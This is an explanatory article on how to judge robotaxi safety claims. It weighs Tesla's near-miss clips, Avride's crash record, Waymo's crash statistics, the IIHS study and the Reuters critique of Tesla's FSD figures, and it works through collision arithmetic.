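Avride, a much smaller company than Waymo, is based in Austin and belongs to Nebius, a technology company launched by Arkady Volozh, the founder of the Russian search company Yandex. The Next Web reports that Avride inherited self-driving technology that Yandex began developing in 2017, and that it started carrying Uber passengers in downtown Dallas on 3 December 2025. By November 2026 it had completed more than 100,000 of those rides and had over 200 vehicles, according to *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026). The cars still carry human monitors, and Avride plans to go fully driverless in 2027.

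NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's crashes in May 2026. The agency says the cars' performance may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" (Reuters, *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas*, 2026). One crash reportedly caused a minor injury. The Dallas Observer reported sixteen crashes in Austin and Dallas. Sergei Kirillov, Avride's chief commercial officer, told Koetsier that the company had had accidents but nothing major, and that it wasn't ready to disclose its safety figures.

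Given that record, it is plausible that an Avride car cut in front of a Cybercab. But the person aboard may have been driving at the time, in which case the clip is not evidence about Avride's software. Avride also runs delivery robots on Austin's sidewalks, so the "Avride vehicle" may not have been a car.

### What a viewer has to assume

A genuine, unedited clip shows that the system detected the other vehicle and responded on that occasion. Nobody inside a Cybercab can brake, because it has no pedals, and a remote operator would probably have been too slow, so the response can be attributed to the car's software. The clip alone can't show whether the car was stopped by the main driving software or by a separate emergency-braking function like those in many new cars.

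To conclude that Cybercabs can be trusted to avoid collisions, a viewer must also assume that the two vehicles would otherwise have collided, that a human driver would have done worse, and that the fleet usually does as well as the car in the clip. To conclude that Tesla drives better than its rivals, the viewer must also assume that the other vehicle was in the wrong.

Fault is hard to judge from a short video. The car that pulls out may have had a green light, or the Cybercab may have been going faster than the other driver could have expected. The videos fit Elluswamy's July claim that other road users were to blame for Tesla's incidents, but Tesla selected the videos.

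A good driver avoids many near misses by slowing down before the other vehicle does anything wrong. A Cybercab that often has to brake hard for other drivers' mistakes may therefore be bad at anticipating them, however well it reacts, even if the Waymo or Avride vehicle was clearly at fault.

### Would the vehicles have collided?

Researchers measure how close a near miss came to a crash with a few simple quantities. The most common is time to collision, the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their present speed and direction:

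time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

Another is the required deceleration, which is how hard a vehicle must brake to avoid hitting something directly ahead:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

Suppose a Cybercab is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, when a stationary car blocks its lane 20 metres ahead. The time to collision is 20 ÷ 13.4, or 1.5 seconds. If the Cybercab brakes at once, it must decelerate at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is firm braking but well within a car's ability. If it takes half a second to react, it has 13.3 metres left and must decelerate at 6.8 m/s². On a dry road, a car with good tyres can manage about 8 m/s², the figure used in the table's last column.

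| Delay before braking | Distance left | Deceleration needed | Result of braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 4.5 m/s² | Stops with 9 m to spare |
| 0.5 s | 13.3 m | 6.8 m/s² | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| 1 s | 6.6 m | 13.6 m/s² | Hits the car at about 19 mph |
| 1.5 s | None | Impossible | Hits the car at about 30 mph |

Half a second separates a safe stop from a serious crash, and a viewer can't judge that by eye. The other vehicle's speed matters just as much. If the Cybercab is travelling at 30 mph and the car 20 metres ahead is moving in the same direction at 20 mph, the closing speed is only 10 mph. The time to collision is then about 4.5 seconds, and the Cybercab can avoid the car by braking at a gentle 0.5 m/s². Through a wide-angle camera, this may look quite similar at first to a situation with a higher closing speed.

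In many near misses, the other vehicle crosses the road instead of stopping in it. Suppose a Waymo starts crossing the Cybercab's lane at 15 mph when the Cybercab is 20 metres away. To clear the lane, the Waymo has to travel the lane's width plus its own length, about 8 metres, which takes about 1.2 seconds. The Cybercab would arrive after 1.5 seconds, so the Waymo would just get clear even if neither vehicle braked. For such cases, researchers use post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and the other reaching it. Here it would be about 0.3 seconds. Braking would still be the right decision, but a caption calling this an avoided collision would be wrong.

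The other vehicle may also have been about to stop. Waymo's and Avride's cars can detect other vehicles and brake too, so a Waymo edging out of a side street may have detected the Cybercab and planned to wait. A prediction that assumes constant speed and direction doesn't account for this possibility.

### Would a human have done worse?

An attentive driver usually needs a second or more to react to something unexpected. In the example, a driver who took one second would hit the stationary car at about 19 mph, while a computer that took half a second would stop in time. If Tesla's clips show hazards that appeared this suddenly, they are evidence of an advantage over human drivers.

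Whether the driver could have stopped in time depends largely on when the hazard became visible. If the driver had seen the car blocking the lane a second earlier, from 33 metres away, a one-second delay before braking would have left 20 metres, enough to stop quite easily. A video that starts when the Cybercab brakes leaves out the footage needed to tell whether the car was visible that much earlier.

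Waymo's researchers handle this with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger. The model's reaction time varies with the situation. It estimates when the other road user's behaviour would have begun to surprise an attentive driver, and allows more time to react when the surprise builds gradually. The researchers then simulate the same conflict with the model driving and compare the results.

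*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon et al., 2022) applied the method to a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona. It put either Waymo's software or the attentive driver model in the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake. The attentive driver model avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Real drivers had crashed in every case, because the researchers selected only crashes. The attentive driver model is therefore a much tougher comparison than the average driver, and Waymo's advantage over it was fairly small.

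Waymo has also used such a model to defend its software after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child was all right. Waymo said the car braked faster than a human probably would have, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. Electrek reports that Waymo also claimed a human would probably have hit the child at twice the speed.

The claim may well be correct, but it only compares the robotaxi with a simulated driver who enters the conflict at the same speed and in the same place. A careful person might have slowed down earlier on seeing children or parked cars near a school, and the comparison doesn't account for that. Waymo also built the model and ran the simulation itself, so outsiders need the inputs to check the result.

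Tesla could make the same kind of comparison for each Cybercab clip. Without one, the claim that a human would have crashed is a guess, though it could be a good guess for any clips where the other vehicle appeared at very short range.

### The clips Tesla chose

Tesla shows successful avoidances but doesn't give a count of all the near misses or any examples of failed avoidances. A viewer can't tell whether the Cybercab avoids 99 out of 100 collisions or nine out of ten, because a fleet with either success rate would soon produce enough good clips for a web page.

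Human drivers also avoid many collisions. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus et al., 2006) used cameras and sensors to record roughly two million miles of ordinary driving in about 100 cars around Washington, DC. It found 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes, many of which were minor contacts. Drivers therefore had about eleven near-crashes for every crash, and one near-crash about every 2,600 miles. If Cybercabs had driven 200,000 miles by mid-October and had near-crashes at that rate, Tesla would have had about 76 to choose from for its videos.

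Failures usually become public through people outside Tesla. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* notes that a rider filmed the Robotaxi that hit bollards in August. TechRadar reported that outsiders then identified the street corner from the footage. The eight Cybercab crashes became public through federal filings. Riders and regulators are selective too. Riders rarely post videos of uneventful trips, for example, so adding this material to Tesla's videos doesn't produce a fair sample.

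Videos of a self-driving car's successes can reveal little about how it will handle a different situation. Kyle Vogt founded Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors later closed. *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* (Herger, 2026) reports that he had a series of videos of people jumping in front of self-driving cars to test them. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's DMV said that Cruise first showed it footage that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Videos of cars stopping for people who jumped in front of them could not have revealed what the software would do with someone trapped underneath.

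Tesla's videos have misled viewers before. Elluswamy testified in 2022 that a 2016 video of a Tesla driving itself wasn't meant to show what customers could buy at the time, and that Tesla had mapped the route in advance. Nothing suggests that Tesla staged the October clips, but the 2016 video is a good reason to ask for the data behind them.

### How often Cybercabs meet Waymos

Austin has so many Waymos that a clip of one in a Cybercab's path may make Waymo look more dangerous than it is. Lambert says Waymo averaged about 406,000 miles a week there in the spring, close to the 438,000 that Tesla reported for its best week in October. The two fleets share many streets, so their cars must meet often.

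Suppose that in one week Cybercabs pass 2,000 Waymos and 200,000 human-driven cars. They have one near miss with a Waymo and 100 with human-driven cars, so the rate for both is one near miss per 2,000 encounters. If Tesla publishes only the clip with the Waymo, viewers will think Waymos are more dangerous than human drivers. A clip with a rival's robotaxi is also more likely to be noticed and shared than one with a pickup truck.

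Fleet growth makes this worse. If both fleets double in size and use the same streets, their cars will meet about four times as often, but each fleet will drive only twice as many miles. Near misses between Cybercabs and Waymos would then become more common per mile even if neither company's software got worse. According to Lambert, Tesla's weekly driverless mileage in Austin had just risen by 30%.

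Crash statistics have a similar gap. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the IIHS's complaint that most companies must disclose crashes but don't disclose mileage, so researchers can't calculate rates or compare companies. Tesla now publishes mileage, which is an improvement, but to judge from the videos whether Waymos are unusually likely to get in a Cybercab's way, readers also need to know how often the two meet.

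The Avride clip is a little different, because Avride has far fewer cars and carries its Uber passengers in Dallas. If Cybercabs rarely meet Avride cars in Austin, a near miss with one is more surprising. But it is only one event and could have happened by chance.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

A complete count of near misses could be more useful than the injury count, especially for the Cybercab, which has driven only 200,000 miles, too few for zero injuries to mean much. At the rate in the 100-Car study, human drivers would have about 76 near-crashes over that distance. If the Cybercab had 38, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

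Near misses are a useful measure of safety only if fewer of them mean fewer crashes, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010), Guo, Klauer, Hankey and colleagues found a strong relationship between the frequency of crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car data. They saw no sign that the two had different causes. Estimates based on near-crashes tended to understate the risk of behaviour such as looking away from the road, but they were right about whether it raised risk, and they were more precise than estimates based on crashes alone.

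Knipling (2015), in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects that the events in such studies are a poor guide to crashes that hurt people, because most are mild and the mix of types differs from that of serious crashes. A near miss while changing lanes in slow traffic may have little in common with a fatal crash at a junction at night. If so, a company could halve its near misses by preventing the common, harmless kind without reducing the number of dangerous ones.

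Knipling's objection seems especially relevant to robotaxis, because their software can fail in ways that human drivers rarely do. Counting near misses with other vehicles would not have predicted the Dallas pothole injury or the two Cybercab crashes that involved a pothole and a kerb. Near-miss counts are probably useful for comparing two versions of the same software on the same streets, but less useful for comparing a robotaxi with a human driver.

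A low count can also come from braking that endangers the drivers behind. A Cybercab that brakes hard for every shadow will seldom hit anything in front of it, but the driver behind may not stop in time. In one of the Cybercab's driverless crashes, another vehicle hit it from behind. It isn't known whether the Cybercab had braked sharply. A video from the front camera alone wouldn't show the danger from behind.

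### What Tesla would have to release

Tesla would have to set a rule for what counts as a near miss before the clips could be evidence about the fleet. The rule might cover any encounter with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds or braking harder than 4.5 m/s². If Tesla chose it after looking at the events, it could still leave out unfavorable ones. Tesla would also have to publish the number of events that meet the rule, including those that ended in contact, and the miles driven by Cybercabs and Model Ys in each city. Sudden stops with nothing in the way belong in a separate count.

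For each clip, outsiders would need the speed of both vehicles and the distance between them, from several seconds before the conflict until both had stopped or driven away. They would also need a log of when the software first detected the other vehicle, when it started to brake and how hard, and whether a remote operator was involved. A researcher could then calculate the time to collision and simulate an attentive driver in the same scene. Uncut footage from all the cameras would help settle who had the right of way. Regulators already use footage in this way. NHTSA's investigators watched several videos of Avride's crashes, according to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*.

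Tesla may have good reasons to withhold some of this, since footage can identify people in the street and detailed logs may help competitors. Tesla could blur faces and give the full logs to an independent researcher instead of posting them. Publishing the number of near misses per million miles, with the rule used to count them, would reveal hardly any trade secrets.

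## What outsiders can check, and how Waymo reports its safety

Outsiders need four things to check a safety claim about driverless taxis: the miles driven in each place and period, a list of crashes with their federal report numbers, a stated human benchmark, and a method they can rerun.

Tesla did not say how many of the 10 million miles that Kothari reports were driven in each city, or how many were driven with a safety monitor aboard. Without both breakdowns, the total is of little use.

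A list of crashes is especially useful when a company claims to have had none of a certain kind, because readers can test that claim by looking for counterexamples in the federal records. If Tesla published a list, readers could see how it had classified the September injury crash that Motorhead found. They could also confirm whether a test driver was aboard when the Cybercab injury in Austin happened, as Webtekno reports.

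A well-documented benchmark specifies the area, years and road types it covers, and any correction for unreported crashes. If the company also releases its data and calculations, a sceptic can alter one assumption and see how much the result changes.

| What an outsider needs | Tesla's Robotaxi report, from published accounts | Waymo's safety page |
|---|---|---|
| Miles by place and period | Partly: a total to 18 October for seven cities (DoNews) and weekly miles for Austin (Lambert) | Yes: driverless miles in five areas through June 2026, with a finer breakdown by district |
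| Crashes that match federal records | No known list, only three zeros without definitions | Yes: a federal report number and an outcome for each crash |
| Human benchmark | Partly: "police data" and the totals of nine and four | Yes: counties, road types, corrections and rates |
| Method others can rerun | None known | Mostly: data files and published papers, but not the mileage logs |

The Tesla column relies on a one-paragraph brief and some news coverage, so Tesla's own page may deserve a better score.

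Tesla publishes its figures much sooner than Waymo. Its report came out four days after the period it covers ended. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) appeared in September and covers Waymo data that end in June. But Waymo times its updates to follow the federal reporting schedule, so readers can compare its list of crashes with NHTSA's records. Tesla could keep its weekly reports and add the report numbers once NHTSA has released the crash records.

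### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with Waymo's benchmark estimate for human drivers over the same distance. Some counts are calculated from the percentages Waymo publishes.

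| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury when vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

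The 95% figure comes from only three crashes. The fleet's long-run average over the same distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The 82% figure for injuries is more certain, with a range of about 79% to 85%. Both ranges assume the benchmark is correct.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo, and a robotaxi has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

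Outsiders can check Waymo's Austin figures. Waymo's crash list marks which Austin crashes injured someone, and outsiders can use its report numbers to find those crashes in NHTSA's records, which give the worst injury and an account of what happened. They can also search those records for Waymo injury crashes missing from the list. Waymo's rate of 0.52 injury crashes per million miles comes to 11 in Austin, against 68 for human drivers. Outsiders can test the 68 with another Waymo file, which gives human crashes, human miles and Waymo's miles for each small square of the map.

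Outsiders still have to trust Waymo on some things, above all the mileage, which comes from its own logs. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was waiting in a legal parking space, because police data don't count such vehicles either. The reasoning is sound, but Waymo chose the exclusions itself, and a researcher would want to see how many crashes they remove.

For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports that it has to request, and it marks a case "unknown" if the report doesn't arrive before publication. There are so few crashes that two more serious ones, confirmed by late reports, would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

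The page also leaves out places where Waymo hasn't driven enough for a statistical comparison. It covers five areas, although Waymo was operating in 11 by May. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. So the 82% reduction may not apply to a freeway trip or to a city where the service is new.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The main outside check on Waymo's figures is the July 2026 IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger. They used crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then cases where the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or no real crash had happened. They then used the written accounts of the remaining crashes to pick out those that a driver would probably have reported to the police.

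That left 159 crashes, 89 of them Waymo's. The researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company had released its driverless mileage. Sixty-four of Waymo's crashes happened during about 50 million miles of driverless operation. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. IIHS found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes.

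The study also helps explain the rear-end collisions in Waymo's own data. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40% less often.

The results by city look quite different from Waymo's.

| Area | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
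| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The Austin result is weak evidence, though it sounds alarming, especially since Austin is also Tesla's main city. Waymo only began limited operation there in 2024, the last year of the study, and IIHS warns that the sample was relatively small. In a small sample, one crash can decide the result. If human drivers would have had 0.96 crashes over the same distance, a fleet with one crash is 4% worse than them, and one with none is 100% better. Waymo's later record of 11 injury crashes against 68 expected is much better evidence about injuries, but it doesn't show how often its cars have minor crashes in Austin.

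San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo does worse there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles by IIHS's measure but better by Waymo's own. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the cause may be that crashes are reported to the police inconsistently. If people in San Francisco rarely report minor crashes, that would make Waymo look worse in IIHS's figures. It would affect injury figures less, because people report injuries more often.

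IIHS did its own analysis, but it had to use Waymo's mileage data and the companies' crash reports, so it can't rule out errors in those. IIHS also has some connection to Waymo, whose page lists David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, under "research partners" and includes a statement from him praising the company for publishing its data.

The researchers read the accounts of several hundred crashes by hand, but they call this method unsustainable as the fleets grow. David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says the federal data aren't good enough for continuous monitoring.

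### Criticism of Waymo's figures

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote in January 2026 that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Fortune (2026) reported his doubt alongside Waymo's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes. The IIHS study has since resolved much of that doubt, because it counts police-reportable crashes whether or not anyone was hurt. However, its comparison covers the same areas and years, but not the same trips at the same hours.

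Another complaint, made in Streetsblog USA's headline on the IIHS study, is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Waymo replies that it is measuring how its cars change current safety. It also says that a lower crash rate doesn't prove a car is "safe enough". It decides whether to release new software using a separate safety case, a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable.

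Waymo has a good answer to the objection about empty seats. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. If empty seats explained most of the reduction in injury crashes, the reduction in airbag crashes should be clearly smaller. Tesla can't yet rely on this argument as much, because it had zero airbag crashes when only four were expected.

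Waymo combines results from several years of software versions into one safety record, which could hide a recent decline in safety. Waymo says that recent miles make up most of the total and that shorter periods would give less certain results. Both points are true, but its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so the company could by now publish injury rates for each year as well as the combined figure.

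Waymo's slogans deserve more criticism than its published data, which outsiders can easily use to check them. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) quotes the company's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That holds for serious-injury crashes, of which human drivers would have had 19 times as many, and for crashes that injure pedestrians. But human drivers would have had only five to six times as many injury crashes overall, so the general claim is exaggerated.

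### Tesla's November 2025 report on FSD (Supervised)

In November 2025, Tesla published safety figures for private owners who use FSD (Supervised) that were more detailed than those in its later Robotaxi report. A few weeks earlier, Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, had called on self-driving companies to release more data. The figures also followed a shareholder vote on 6 November that, according to Collision Repair Mag, approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion.

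The main claims were seven times fewer major collisions, seven times fewer minor ones and five times fewer collisions off the highway. A major collision is roughly one in which an airbag or another restraint deploys. Tesla counts it against FSD (Supervised) if the software was on at impact or within the five seconds before.

The report gave no injury rates, probably because Tesla relies on signals its cars send automatically, which can show that an airbag deployed but not that someone has a sore neck. In explaining its choice of government data, Tesla also says it prefers a source that is "not limited by injury outcomes". The Robotaxi report does make a claim about injuries, so Tesla must learn about them some other way, such as through passenger complaints.

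Tesla calculated the American average by dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It was right to count vehicles rather than crashes. But many cars need towing after crashes that don't set off airbags, so the human figure includes milder crashes than Tesla's own figure does.

The same estimate also feeds into the other two claims. The towing data contain no minor collisions, so Tesla calculated the national rate for them from its own cars:

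US minor rate = US major rate × (minor collisions ÷ major collisions in manually driven Teslas)

If the US rate for major collisions is three times too high, so is the rate for minor ones. Tesla similarly used its own cars to divide the US average between highways and other roads. The three claims are therefore not independent, although they look like separate pieces of evidence.

Tesla considers its comparison with manually driven Teslas the most valid one. It is better than the national comparison because both groups drive similar cars that report crashes in the same way. But owners choose when to turn on FSD (Supervised), and they may well drive themselves in difficult traffic. The five-second rule also skews the comparison. If an owner sees a hazard, takes over and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts a manual crash, which improves the software's record and worsens the drivers'.

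Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the report "marketing puffery" and thinks nothing useful follows from it. That seems slightly too harsh, since the comparison between Teslas has some value, but his criticism is fair for the claim of seven times fewer collisions.

### The Reuters investigation and the senators' letter

Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy of Reuters examined these figures in detail in *Why Tesla's AI trainers don't trust its self-driving tech - or its safety stats*, published on 28 May 2026. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade site, carries the full text. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters, and ten considered the result misleading marketing.

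Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, measured the effect of comparing airbag crashes with towing crashes. Tesla's executives had claimed in 2025 that the company's driver-assistance systems made a car ten times safer. When Benedetti counted only airbag crashes for both groups, Teslas using the systems went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle. If the same correction applies to the later claim of seven times fewer collisions, that figure falls to a little over two.

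Benedetti doesn't accept even the figure of three as a measure of safety. For example, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old. FSD (Supervised) also does most of its driving on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Motorhead finds that city driving has since grown from 36% of FSD's miles in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 report, while Tesla's claim has risen to nine times fewer major collisions.

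Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions. NHTSA referred questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, and the commission declined to comment.

Several of these criticisms don't apply to Robotaxi. A passenger can't take over a Cybercab just before a crash, and Tesla doesn't compare city taxis with its highway drivers. The criticism about the age of the cars still applies. It is unclear whether Tesla used towing data again to estimate four airbag deployments for human drivers. Waymo's Austin benchmark would give more than four, so even if Tesla repeated the mistake, it hasn't produced an inflated number for that city.

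Former employees told Reuters that Tesla filmed the streets of its first Austin Robotaxi zone for months and trained the software on particular manoeuvres there. If that is right, a good record in Austin is weaker evidence of safety in Houston or Tampa, and mileage figures for each city matter more. The employees also described a team that reviewed near misses with pedestrians. In *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its requests for exemptions in Europe, Tesla counts events such as emergency braking, which it says happens 74% to 84% less often with FSD (Supervised) than in manually driven Teslas. Tesla can evidently count near misses in private cars, so it should be able to count them in its taxis.

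Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the Reuters findings in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment a car needs to report it, so Tesla's automatic system may miss some of the worst crashes. These missing crashes would affect the comparison with national data more than the comparison between Teslas, because they would be missing from both groups of Teslas in the same way.

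The senators asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage, fleet size, road types and operating conditions, along with the data behind any public safety claim. NHTSA's position is, in effect, that the Standing General Order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies. The agency asked in the Federal Register for approval to keep collecting the crash reports for three more years. Unless NHTSA adds a mileage requirement, outsiders will depend on what each company chooses to publish.

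### NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab

*US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 September that NHTSA was in contact with Tesla about the Cybercab. The agency also opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the rules for building and equipping new vehicles. As of September, NHTSA was still evaluating the rollout and had announced no violation.

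American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can ask for evidence afterwards, test the vehicle and require a recall if it fails a standard. Regulators wrote many of the standards for cars with drivers, so a car without a steering wheel or pedals is awkward to certify. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story*, describes a federal rule change in July that removed an obstacle for such cars. Tesla still has to show that the Cybercab meets the standards that apply to it.

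The standards don't measure how often a car crashes. They may require it to stop within a certain distance on a test track or protect a dummy in a crash test. Passing those tests doesn't show that the software will notice a red light or slow down for a pothole, so a Cybercab could meet every standard and still crash often. Tesla might also have to recall the Cybercab for breaking a rule about its controls, even if it had never hurt anyone.

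The two questions overlap because good brakes can make a crash less severe and good seat belts can prevent an injury. But the eight Cybercab crashes that Loynds reports can't show whether Tesla certified the car correctly, and if the inquiry finds no problems, that wouldn't confirm the three zeros.

NHTSA's defect investigations more directly address how well Tesla's software drives. In May the agency had four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. One concerns dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Those cars had human drivers who were supposed to step in, so the cases can't be used to calculate a crash rate for Robotaxi, but they are examples of specific mistakes to look for in its crash reports.
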